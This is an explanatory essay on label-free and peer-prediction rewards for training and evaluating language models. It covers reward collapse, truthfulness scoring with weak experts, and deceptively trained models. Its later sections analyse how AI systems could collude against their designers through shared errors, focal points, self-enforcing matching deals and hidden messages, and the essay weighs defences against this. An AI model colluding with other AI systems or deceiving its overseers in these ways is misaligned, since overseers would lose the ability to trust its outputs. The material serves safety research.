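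A frozen copy breaks the cycle because its votes never change. The model's tilt then increases by the same amount at each step, and always answering "0" earns a reward only on questions where the copy's majority answer was already "0". A slow copy slows the cycle but doesn't break it, so very long training could still collapse. After 300 steps, the tilt is 31 times its initial size with a frozen copy, about 36 times with the slowest copy, and about 6,400 times with the copy that moves 1% closer to the model at each step.

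A frozen partner can't drift, but its labels never improve. When Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the copy, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 51.7% instead of 54.4% on the AMC, another American maths competition, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 45.0% instead of 49.8% on MATH-500.

Researchers who train networks on unlabelled images faced this choice earlier. In BYOL, a method from 2020, one network sees an altered version of an image and predicts a second network's output for another altered version. The second network's weights are a moving average of the first's. Both networks could satisfy this objective by producing the same output for every image, but in practice they didn't. BYOL also uses a *stop-gradient*, so each update changes only the predicting network and treats the other's output as fixed. Without this, training could reduce the error by moving the target toward the prediction. Later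 in 2020, Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He found that a similar method could work without the moving average, but that without the stop-gradient it produced the same output for every image.

A stop-gradient alone does not prevent collapse in language models. Majority-vote training already treats the label as fixed during each update, but it still collapses because the next label comes from the updated model. Taking labels from a slowly updated copy addresses this by delaying the effect of each update on the labels. DINO, an image method from 2021, also subtracts the second network's average output across images. This keeps one output from dominating for every image, much as multi-task payments subtract the agreement expected by chance.

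The slow copy hasn't had an advantage in every comparison. In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult maths questions with several label-free rewards, including self-voting and the slow copy. Self-voting scored highest, averaging 42.7% on maths tests and 67.0% on general reasoning tests. Bo Han is an author of both *DE-Venus* and *Co-rewarding*, so the two comparisons aren't fully independent. They used different training questions, and self-voting may do well if a run ends before it collapses.

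### Partners that read the response

Models can also learn from each other without voting separately. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, have three models answer a question in turn, and each sees the earlier responses before writing its own. The last response, $y_N$, serves as the group's answer. For each earlier response $y_i$ to question $x$, the program calculates

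$$r_i = \log p_i(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \log p_i(y_N \mid x),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability assigned by the model that wrote $y_i$. This is the *pointwise mutual information*, which is high if reading $y_i$ makes the group's answer much easier to predict. The models change places during training, so each sometimes writes the last response.

This score then sets the size of the update, but not in the way an agreement payment would. Each model trains to make its own response more probable, with a weight of

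$$\frac{1}{1+e^{r_i/3}}.$$

A response with a score of 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with a score of −3 gets 0.73. The rule therefore reinforces responses more strongly when they are less useful for predicting the group's answer. Feng and colleagues describe the larger updates as corrections toward the group's answer, but it isn't clear why the updates would have that effect, since the loss raises the probability of the model's own response.

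Accuracy nevertheless rose by an average of 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 points on three sets of maths problems. The main experiments trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on the test questions, without the answers. The baseline models had trained on questions from a different collection, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues also prove that the models can only improve, but their equations contain no term that could make a model worse. The equations also allow the group's answer to start out better than any single model's, so a trainer can't use the proof to judge whether collapse is likely.

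A simpler measurement in the same paper is better evidence about the value of a different model. Feng and colleagues drew several solutions from one model and found which solution each model assigned the highest probability. They then measured how much using that solution improved accuracy over using the first one drawn. In most cases, the largest improvement came from the choice of a model other than the one that had written the solutions.

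Such a probability can also serve directly as the reward. In Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, a model earns more when a separate, frozen model finds its response more predictable. This doesn't require a final answer that a program can compare, so it works for open-ended requests such as explaining how vaccines work. In its simplest form, the expected reward is

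$$\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)] = -H(\pi_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_\phi$ is its partner. The KL divergence pulls the model toward its partner. The other term, $H$, is the entropy, which measures the variety of the model's responses, and the minus sign means that variety lowers the reward. Without any other constraint, the best strategy is always to give the one response that the partner considers most probable. This resembles the ESP game, where "bird" is a safer label than "woodcock".

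Gorbett and Shirazi trained small models on 5,000 instructions and had two larger language models judge the responses to 805 test prompts. The judges preferred the trained version of Qwen2.5-0.5B to the original 71.4% of the time, counting a tie as half. Two models that had already learned to follow instructions improved much less, scoring 52.5% and 53.3% against their original versions.

Qwen2.5-0.5B was also trained with different partners. With a partner that had random weights, and so knew nothing about language, it still scored 55.8% against the original model. Using Qwen2.5-0.5B itself as the partner gave 63.0%, and the largest model from another family gave 70.0%. Much of the gain therefore didn't depend on using a different model as the partner. The best partner was also much larger, so the remaining difference may reflect its ability as well as its independence. Partners from another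 family weren't always better, since the smallest, with 270 million parameters, ranked last among the partners with trained weights.

A partner that rewards predictable text can also reward false statements. Asked for the capital of Australia, the original Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct correctly answered Canberra in one sentence. After training, it falsely added that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over 3 million people. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that longer training could make a model imitate its partner or settle into a few stock responses, though they didn't observe either. They argue that a penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this drift, but they list the penalty's weight as zero in their settings.

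## Can peer prediction make language models more truthful?

Qiu and colleagues, like Gorbett and Shirazi, compute their reward from another model's probabilities, but they reward a response for making another respondent's answer easier to predict. They use this reward to train a model to be more truthful and to compare models when there is no trusted judge.

### Source, target and expert

Several models, called participants, answer the same question separately. In each round of scoring, one participant is the *source*, whose answer earns the payment, and another is the *target*. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how probable the target's answer is, both with and without the source's answer to read. The source earns

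$$\log \Pr[\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}] - \log \Pr[\text{target's answer}].$$

This is pointwise mutual information again, but here a third model calculates it, and a higher value always means a higher reward. The program goes through every pair of participants in both orders, repeats this with each expert, and adds up the results. A participant earns nothing as the target, but it also takes a turn as the source with the same answer.

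Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the target's answer is "408". A weak expert might give that answer a probability of 2% before seeing the source's answer. If the source has written that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68 and the total is 408, the probability might rise to 64%. This is a 32-fold increase, so the source scores $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. Shared wording adds much less. If both answers open with "Let's solve this step by step", and the expert already gave that opening a probability of 80%, raising it to 100% adds only 0.3 bits. A source can also score highly without using any of the target's words, as long as its reasoning makes the target's answer much more probable to the expert.

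The yes/no example, in which two systems are each right 80% of the time, shows what happens to a dishonest source. Without the source, the expert gives each answer a probability of 0.5. If it trusts the source, it gives the source's answer a probability of 0.68. A match then earns the source 0.44 bits, and a mismatch loses it 0.64 bits. The table gives the source's average payment when the target is honest.

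| What the source does | Expert assumes the source is honest | Expert knows what the source does |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 0.096 bits | 0.096 bits |
| Always says "yes" | −0.100 bits | 0 |
| Swaps "yes" and "no" | −0.296 bits | 0.096 bits |

Whether the method penalizes lying therefore depends on what information the expert has about the source. In the experiments, the expert is given a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions independently. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The program makes the expert output Bob's actual answer word for word and records the probability the expert assigned to it. A second prompt leaves Alice out. Both prompts include Bob's earlier answers, so the effects of habits he repeats on every question should mostly cancel out. But the first prompt also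 includes Alice's earlier answers, and a capable expert could infer from them that she lies.

Since the program scores the full text of an answer, including the reasoning, the final answer may contribute little to the score. If the source's text makes each of 300 word pieces in the target's answer 2% more probable, that adds 8.6 bits to the score, while raising the probability of the right final answer from 10% to 90% adds only 3.2. This is fine if the reasoning became more predictable, but a shared style that varies from question to question could add the same amount.

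As printed, the first of the paper's two algorithms also uses each source as its own target. Any answer is easy to predict from itself, so these rounds would reward unusual text most. The proofs and the second algorithm exclude these rounds.

Qiu and colleagues explain in a set of slides why they need a third role. They start from the idea that someone who knows more can predict the answers of someone who knows less, but not the other way round. For example, a circle of radius 1 turns 4 times when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The ratio of the radii accounts for 3 turns, and going around the circle adds one more. Most people answer 3. Someone who knows the right answer can often guess that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4.

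If participants were rewarded both for predicting others and for being hard to predict, a participant could predict the others honestly and answer the question at random. Having a separate expert make the predictions prevents this, because a participant can then earn a reward only through its answer.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that all participants and experts assign the same probabilities to every combination of the participants' private answers. The program that calculates the scores doesn't need these probabilities. Under this assumption, Qiu and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for every participant to report its private answer and every expert to report its true probabilities. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score.

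The proof has two parts. First, if everyone else is honest, a source that alters its answer gives the expert a worse basis for predicting the target, so on average it can't gain. Second, if everyone alters their answers in some agreed way, the experts learn to interpret the altered answers, and each participant's average reward is the mutual information between those answers. By the data-processing inequality, this can't exceed the reward for honest answers, though it equals that reward if everyone swaps "yes" and "no".

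Experts earn a separate payment, which is highest on average when their probabilities are accurate, but the experiments didn't use it. Qiu and colleagues used small, existing models as experts and assumed they were honest, reasoning that weaker models tend not to deceive. That may be reasonable, but the theorem requires experts to be accurate as well as honest, and a model with 135 million parameters won't accurately estimate the probabilities of a much larger model's answers.

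"Honest" here means only that a participant reports the answer it worked out. If every participant believes the circle turns three times, 3 is the honest answer and earns a high reward, even if it is wrong.

The second theorem drops the shared prior, which Qiu and colleagues call unrealistic. Participants and experts may now have different beliefs, provided that all of these come independently from one population and don't differ without limit. Let $I_0$ be the most that one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's, and let $L_0$ be the most that two members of the population can differ in the log-probability they give to an answer. With $k$ possible answers, and $R$ standing for $(I_0+L_0)/\epsilon$, suppose the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

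$$16R\,\log\!\left(R+\frac{k}{\delta}\right).$$

Then, with probability $1-\delta$, honesty is an approximate equilibrium, in which no one can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only their own strategy. Intuitively, a lie tailored to one listener's beliefs doesn't work on a large and varied audience. This theorem covers the second algorithm, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm, and it doesn't show that honesty gives higher rewards than other equilibria.

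The guarantee from this bound requires large groups. Suppose $I_0 = L_0 = 1$, which limits each kind of difference to a factor of about 2.7, and the target is $\epsilon = 0.1$ with 95% probability. The formula then gives about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts for a four-choice question, and 1.6 million of each for free text of up to about 1,000 characters. The experiments had at most 16 participants and six experts. Because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, smaller groups may be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

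Neither theorem gives a participant a reason to reveal something that only it knows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a participant isn't penalized for leaving out a fact that doesn't help predict anyone else's answer. This is the birdwatcher's problem with "woodcock", and it is awkward for a method meant for models that know more than their overseers. They again propose a large and diverse group, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one who knows a fact.

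The theorems also don't establish that training will reach the honest equilibrium. Feng, Yu and Chen note that the usual honesty results in peer prediction assume players who form and update beliefs by the rules of probability. Training just makes a language model more likely to write whatever scored well, so experiments are needed to find out whether it becomes more truthful.

### Undoing deceptive training

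Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including maths, law, medicine and reading comprehension. They reworded multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out an answer, and used the answer key only to measure accuracy. They used half the questions for training and the rest for testing.

The researchers first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers written by a model. Then they tried to reverse the damage. Four copies of the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, one of them instructed to give false but convincing answers. SmolLM-135M, a 135-million-parameter model, acted as the only expert. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, producing 120,000 pairs. They then trained the damaged model on these pairs with *direct preference optimization*, a method that makes the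 better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

This recovered most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive training. Two comparison runs instead ranked the answers by a model judge's scores from 1 to 10, and both recovered less. One judge was SmolLM-135M itself, and the other was Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times as large.

Impressively, a tiny model can produce a useful training signal, though it couldn't do so by grading answers. In a related test, a judge with 360 million parameters gave both honest and deceptive answers average scores above 9 out of 10. The comparison with the 7-billion-parameter judge is more telling, since the expert that beat that judge could hardly have answered most of the questions itself.

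But the task was fairly easy in other respects. Llama-3.1-8B had the relevant knowledge before the deceptive training, which adjusted only a small set of added weights, so the second round of training may have needed only to restore its earlier behavior. Also, three of the four answers to each question came from honest copies of one model. Those three would tend to be similar, so many measures of how well an answer matches the others would have ranked the deceptive one last. Beating a judge therefore doesn't show that this payment is better than a simpler measure of similarity.

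Training an ordinary Llama model the same way hardly changed its accuracy. Qiu and colleagues take this as a hint that the score also works on models that haven't trained on it. The training at least did no obvious harm, but the experiment supports a narrower claim than its headline: the training helped to repair a model that had learned to lie and did little for the truthfulness of one that hadn't.

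They also conclude that the method is robust against optimization pressure. I'd put less weight on that, because the training was *offline*, meaning the program scored a fixed set of answers once and the model then learned from the resulting pairs. The model never tried new kinds of answers to see how they scored. All the answers in the pairs came from four copies of Llama told to be honest or deceptive, so a trick that none of the copies used couldn't be rewarded.

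In *online* training, the model keeps writing new answers, the program scores them, and each update builds on the last. The majority-vote runs that collapsed were trained this way, and some improved for hundreds of steps first. With the expert-based reward, a model might learn to add a forecast of what other models usually write, including their common mistakes, because this helps the expert as much as a better answer does. It might also find phrases that shift a small expert's probabilities for no good reason. If the participants learned too, they could drift toward answers that are easy to predict from one another. One round of offline training can't show whether any of this would happen.

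*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) avoids the issue by leaving the models' weights unchanged. One model generates answers, and several others, built on different base models, evaluate them. The evaluators earn a score based on the determinant, like Kong's payment. The method guarantees a limit on how much the evaluators lose while they learn, but without weight training, it can't show how such payments would work over long training.

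### Scoring strong models with a weak expert

The same score can rank models without any training. Qiu and colleagues had Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answer all 37,079 questions, with Mistral-7B as the expert. Larger models tended to score higher, even though the expert was smaller than all three.

How well the score tracked accuracy varied a lot by subject.

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
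|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical subjects | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Each data point appears to be one model's average in one domain, since three models in 85 domains give the 255 points reported. The correlations therefore mix differences between models with differences between domains, and those for single subjects must be based on few points. Differences between domains could explain the negative correlation for general knowledge. In an easy domain, the expert may already know the answers, so the source adds little and scores low even though it is accurate. The score could then still rank models correctly within each domain. But a correlation of −0.56 gives a designer little reason to rely on the score to judge whether a model is truthful about general facts.

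In another set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues measured how well a participant's score predicted its honesty. The participants in each test were copies of one model, with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and differed only in whether they were told to answer honestly or deceptively. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

The peer prediction score separated honest answers from deceptive ones more clearly when the participants were larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size. Model judges did worse as the size gap grew, and their scores were worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

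Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert needs the source. A strong expert might give the target's answer a probability of 80% without help and 90% with an honest source, which earns the source a reward of 0.17 bits. A weak expert might go from 10% to 60%, for a reward of 2.6 bits, and a misleading source can also do it more harm. Another possible reason is that a strong expert may notice from the three earlier questions that the source's answers are false and discount the next one, so that lying lowers the source's reward by less. The trend must also end at some point, since an expert too weak to understand the source's answer would give every source about the same reward.

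Adding participants made the score a better guide to honesty. Adding experts did too, at least when the smaller experts got more weight. The trend also held when the participants came from different model families. It held again in the most realistic of these tests, which used MisleadLM, a model that picked up deceptive behaviour during ordinary training on human feedback instead of following a deceptive prompt.

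Peer prediction takes a moderate amount of extra computing. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter participants on the whole question set with a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, while a judge of the same size takes 10 to 30 hours to score one model.

### When several participants deceive

In the training experiment, the lone deceiver faced three honest copies. Qiu and colleagues also scored groups of four in which one, two or three participants were deceptive. With one expert, deception scored higher than honesty once at least half the group was deceptive, but with a smaller expert, the score still penalised deception in most domains.

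The change at one half is unsurprising. If we leave out self-predictions, each participant's score depends on how well its answer helps the expert predict the other three. With one deceiver, an honest participant's answer is used to predict two honest answers and one deceptive one, while the deceiver's is used to predict three honest answers. With three deceivers, the honest participant's answer is used to predict only deceptive answers, while each deceiver's is used to predict two deceptive answers and one honest one. If the deceivers tend to tell similar lies, one deceiver's lie helps the expert predict another's.

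Why the smaller expert resisted is less clear. Perhaps it couldn't infer from three examples that Alice and Bob were both lying, so a false answer did little to help it predict the target's answer, even when that was false too. If so, its advantage comes from a lack of skill and might not last against deceivers that learned to write for that expert.

Each deceiver in this test followed its own instruction to mislead, without trying to help the others. Any similarity between their lies arose because they were copies of one model with the same prompt. The test therefore measures the effect of widespread dishonesty, which is a milder problem than coordinated dishonesty. The paper lists collusion as a limitation because its theorems cover only cases where one participant changes strategy alone.

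The slides propose making the group larger and more diverse, possibly including people, much as blockchains rely on many independent members to withstand a few dishonest ones. Qiu and colleagues describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution. They leave open how to make the method collusion-proof and how to train sources, targets and experts together.

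## What changes when each system can predict the other?

Most guarantees for these payments concern equilibria, which only rule out gains when one system changes its strategy alone. In the 80% example, a system that switches to "always yes" alone lowers its match rate from 68% to 50%, but two that switch together always match. Two copies of one model are unlikely to switch separately, because whatever makes one switch, such as a training update or a line of reasoning, tends to make the other switch too.

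Suppose that when A switches, B makes the same switch with probability $c$. A's chance of a match is then

$$c + 0.5(1-c),$$

which is more than 0.68 once $c$ exceeds 0.36. When the designer subtracts chance agreement, the same threshold applies to answering by word count, which earns 0.50 if B joins in and nothing if B stays honest, compared with 0.18 for joint honesty.

Training in small steps is more likely to lead both systems to always say "yes" if they start doing so on the same questions. Suppose each system starts saying "yes" automatically on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions, chosen at random and independently of the other. Their match rate becomes $0.68 - 0.36\varepsilon + 0.68\varepsilon^2$. This falls until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 26% and only recovers to 0.68 at about 53%, so training in small steps would tend to undo the change. But copies are likely to start saying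 "yes" automatically on the same questions, such as the longest ones. If they do, the match rate is $0.68 + 0.32\varepsilon$, which rises from the start.

Systems that can predict each other may agree in harmful ways because they make the same mistakes, because the same answer is the obvious choice for both, or because they deliberately work together against the designer.

### Shared errors

Let $r$ be the correlation between the two systems' errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always go wrong on the same questions. When each system is right 80% of the time, both are wrong with probability

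$$0.2 \times 0.2 + r \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16r,$$

and both are right with probability $0.64 + 0.16r$. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers always match, so the match rate is the sum of these, or $0.68 + 0.32r$.

| Error correlation | Match rate | Reward after subtracting chance agreement | Chance that a matched answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 89% |
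| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 86% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 80% |

Both systems are honest and 80% accurate in every row. As their errors become more alike, their reward rises, while their agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help, because shared errors vary from question to question just as right answers do.

A trainer who sees the reward rise can't tell whether the systems became more accurate or their errors became more correlated. If the errors start out independent, raising their correlation by about 0.19 while accuracy stays fixed increases the match rate as much as improving A's accuracy from 80% to 90%. Two systems that always share their errors produce the same pattern of reports as two perfect systems, so no payment based only on the reports can favour the perfect pair.

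The value of agreement depends on the assumption that the two systems' errors are independent, which the designer can test by checking a small sample of matched answers against trusted ones. In a sample of 50, about 3 should be wrong if the errors are independent and about 10 if they are identical. This check wouldn't correct the incentive.

Real models seem to share errors. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research by Kim and colleagues, which found that language models' answers are highly correlated when they are wrong. The overlap varies between pairs, and in the Co-RL measurements it was smaller for models from different families.

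### Answers that both find obvious

A *focal point* is an answer that players choose without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious. If two people can win a prize by naming the same number from 1 to 100, they often choose 1, 50 or 100, although any number would win if both chose it. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea to explain this kind of coordination.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options for one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. In one version of the task, a player simply picks an option. In another, the player earns points only if a partner picks the same one. Each model answered each question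 90 times, with the options in three orders.

The score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Choosing at random gives a score of 1, and with five options the maximum is 5. The table compares people with groups of large language models, where each group is either all Llama or all Qwen.

| Task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
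| Amsterdam, pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched only slightly more often than chance until they had a reason to coordinate, whereas the models matched about twice as often as chance even without one. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly did better than the groups in which Aharon and colleagues mixed models from different families. Aharon and colleagues report that people also beat single-family groups on those questions, but in these scores the Llama group is ahead of people.

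Changing the prompt had a large effect. Telling models that they and their partners came from the city in question raised the Llama score to 2.59 for Amsterdam and 2.66 for Nottingham, and the Qwen score to 2.80 and 2.31. Most models split between two times of the week without this prompt, but nearly all chose Saturday night with it, as most people had. Advising models to choose the option most unlike the others had mixed results and reduced the Qwen score for Nottingham to 1.69.

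Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning did not reliably improve matching. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. When choosing among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, while people who were guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000.

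Choosing the first option worked badly in this experiment because the order of the options varied. Two systems in an output-agreement scheme would usually see the options in the same order, so if both always chose the first one, they would match every time and their answers would reveal nothing about the question. The experiment may therefore understate how easily such a pair could coordinate.

Ballestero and colleagues put 12 open-ended requests to 16 models, 50 times each, and to 301 people. The requests included naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Depending on the condition, the researchers asked for any valid answer, or promised a reward either for matching a partner's answer or for giving a different one.

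| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The percentages are how often the two answers matched. Two different models matched far more often than two people did, and copies of the same model matched in more than a quarter of cases even when the instructions rewarded them for differing. Gemma3-27B, a Google model, gave the same answer as its copies about 92% of the time under all three instructions.

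The models did more than repeat their usual answers. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when any positive number would do and 78.8% when they had to match. The letter "e", the most common in English, went from their fifth most common answer to about half of all answers. In their written reasoning, the models often discussed what another player would find obvious. But telling them that their partner was an identical copy had little effect. On average, it raised matching by 1.7 percentage points when they were rewarded for matching and lowered it by 2.0 points when they were rewarded for differing, and neither change was statistically significant.

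These results matter most for questions that a model can't answer well. Suppose two systems each solve half of a set of hard maths problems, with independent errors and wrong answers that rarely coincide. Their honest answers would match about 25% of the time. If each system instead wrote "1" as often as the models in this experiment did, they would match at least 62% of the time.

Neither experiment shows that models would do this. The questions had no right answers, so a model didn't have to give up a correct answer to match its partner, and it wasn't learning from repeated rewards. The experiments do show that models can find a common answer without training together or exchanging messages.

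### Why a matching agreement enforces itself

Firms may collude deliberately by agreeing to charge high prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that a stable cartel needs a way to detect cheating and a credible way to punish it. In an invented example, two firms each earn a profit of 10 at the agreed price and 4 if they compete. A firm that secretly undercuts the agreed price while the other keeps to it earns 15. The table compares this example with two systems that have agreed to say "yes" to every question.

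| What happens | Profit in the cartel | Reward for matching |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 10 each | 1 each |
| One breaks it, and the other keeps it | 15 for the one that breaks it | 0.50 for the one that breaks it |
| Neither keeps it | 4 each | 0.68 each |

Each firm in a cartel gains by cheating, so the cartel lasts only if its members monitor each other and can retaliate. The two systems don't need to monitor or threaten each other, because whichever one breaks their deal is paid less. If one starts answering honestly while its partner keeps saying "yes", it loses half a point per question. A deal to answer by word count holds for the same reason when the designer subtracts chance agreement.

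Some of the usual defences against cartels are therefore less useful here. Auctioneers can use sealed bids so that a cartel member can undercut the others without being caught immediately. Output agreement already hides each system's answer from its partner, which makes collusion harder to arrange but doesn't give either system a reason to break a collusive deal. If the systems can exchange text for some other purpose, they might also hide messages in it.

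Leniency programmes encourage cartel members to confess. In a European case against truck manufacturers, MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI systems, in which the first to report collusion escapes the penalty and later reports earn less. Such a rule could work if the penalty were credible and outweighed the reward from continuing to collude. If exposure returned both systems to honest answers, each would lose 0.32 points on every remaining question. A system that planned ahead and had 10,000 questions left would confess only for more than 3,200 points in rewards or avoided penalties. The rule would not help when two systems match only because they share errors or a focal point, since neither has any collusion to report.

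Another option is to penalise suspicious behaviour. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to collude, but collusion almost disappeared when the penalty for charging above the market average was large enough. A similar penalty for unusually high agreement would also punish pairs that agree because both systems are accurate.

### Drexler's case that designers can avoid collusion

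The claim that advanced AI systems would inevitably collude has discouraged some researchers from using them to check each other. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that designers can readily prevent collusion among question-answering systems, even superintelligent ones, and he repeats the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. To refute the claim of inevitability, he only needs to show that some practical arrangements would resist collusion. An example of an arrangement that fails doesn't answer him, because he doesn't claim that every group of systems would be safe.

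The table applies his conditions to a pair of systems that earn rewards for matching.

| What makes collusion harder | Does it apply to the pair? |
|---|---|
| Many systems would have to take part | No, two are enough |
| A single refusal defeats the plan | Yes, but the system that refuses loses reward |
| The systems have different histories and opposed goals | Often not, and both earn more by matching |
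| Communication is limited | Yes, while they answer |
| Each decision is made once, and others can't observe it | Not in training, where rewards carry information about the partner's answers over many rounds |
| The systems don't share knowledge of their situation | Uncertain, since both may recognise the kind of task |

Drexler's own designs look quite different from such a pair. Several dissimilar systems propose answers, and other systems earn rewards for finding faults in those answers. Each system sees only the information its task requires. The models stay fixed while they work through a series of questions, so they can't gradually adapt to each other. A single critic might then expose a false answer that the others had agreed on.

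Critics reply that if much more intelligent systems could all do better by cooperating, they would probably find a way. Each might predict how the others reason, then cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. Two systems with different goals could still both prefer defeating the designer together to being shut down, so only exactly opposed goals would rule out every bargain.

Copies pose a more immediate problem. A copy that assumes the others will choose as it does has no reason to betray them, because it expects them to betray it in return. Nobody has a reliable way to train a model to treat a copy as a separate player. Drexler proposes counting copies as one source of information and giving important checking roles to different systems. He also suggests limiting their access to information such as the time, which would make it harder for them to coordinate.

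Keeping information about one language model from another is also hard, because they are trained on much of the same text. Some people who accept Drexler's case for large, varied groups still expect two-player arrangements to end in collusion as the players become more capable.

Drexler's argument is strongest against the claim that collusion is inevitable in every design. It gives little reassurance when two similar systems are rewarded for matching outputs, because either system can end the collusion alone but loses reward by doing so. Varied histories and limited communication make collusion harder to start, but the systems have no incentive to stop colluding unless the reward rule changes.

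### Different information and changing partners

Giving the two systems different information can make their errors less alike. Shuffling the answer options differently for each system takes almost no effort and stops them from matching by always choosing the first one. Rewording the question for one system is also easy, and it made Yang and colleagues' models disagree more, but it doesn't stop both systems from always answering "0".

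Withholding evidence from each system goes further, but makes each one less accurate. Suppose the systems are each right 80% of the time with an error correlation of 0.5, so that 86% of their matched answers are right. If the designer gives each system only part of the evidence and their errors become independent, matched answers will be right 90% of the time if each system's accuracy falls to 75%, but only 84% of the time if it falls to 70%. In the second case, the designer would have done better to show both systems all the evidence.

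Changing partners can prevent a small group from profiting from a private agreement. Suppose ten systems answer questions in random pairs, and none can recognise its partner. If two of them always say "yes", they meet each other in only one round out of nine, or about 11% of the time. "Always yes" earns more than honesty only above 26%, so at least four of the ten would have to join. The designer has to run ten systems instead of two, and the systems must actually differ from one another. Idowu and colleagues note that developers can copy an AI system or alter it slightly at almost no cost, so all ten could be versions of one model.

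Random pairing does much less to prevent matching on focal points, because systems can choose the same obvious answer without a shared history. Anonymity may not help much either. Ballestero and colleagues found that matching differed little on average whether the instructions described the partner as another language model, an identical copy or a person.

### Unrelated models

Pairing a model with a different one reduces the errors and habits they share. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, this lowered agreement under the matching reward from 72% to 53%, but different models still matched more often than people did. A designer also has to find and run a second model of suitable ability, because a stronger model may lose its incentive to report what a weaker partner can't detect.

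Making copies behave more randomly is a poor substitute. Ballestero and colleagues raised the models' *temperature*, a setting that makes their choice of words more random. Agreement fell slightly, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Telling the models to act for people of different ages, occupations and backgrounds brought their answers closer to people's but didn't close the gap. When the models listed up to 100 valid answers and then chose one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. That method suits naming cities, but a system that picks its answer at random can't use what it has worked out about the question.

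People are less predictable partners for a model than other models are. When Aharon and colleagues combined people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the matching score was 0.54 lower for Amsterdam and 0.87 lower for Nottingham than for people alone. A human partner might therefore weaken the models' focal points, but paying people to answer every question would give up much of the scheme's saving.

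### Opposed payments

Another approach is to make one system's gain the other's loss, but this requires some outside way to decide which system was right. Rewarding A for matching and B for differing isn't enough. If A were honest, B would do best to report the opposite of its own signal, and A would then want to reverse its answers too.

In a *zero-sum prediction contest*, two systems each give a probability for an event. Once the outcome is known, the designer scores both forecasts and pays each system its own score minus the other's. The two payments always add up to zero, so no agreement between the systems can raise both.

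Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and both systems have agreed to say 50%. The designer measures each forecast's error by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average error is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.16 for a forecast of 80%. A system that breaks the agreement and says 80% therefore gains 0.09 on average and its partner loses the same amount, so each system has an incentive to cheat, as members of a cartel do.

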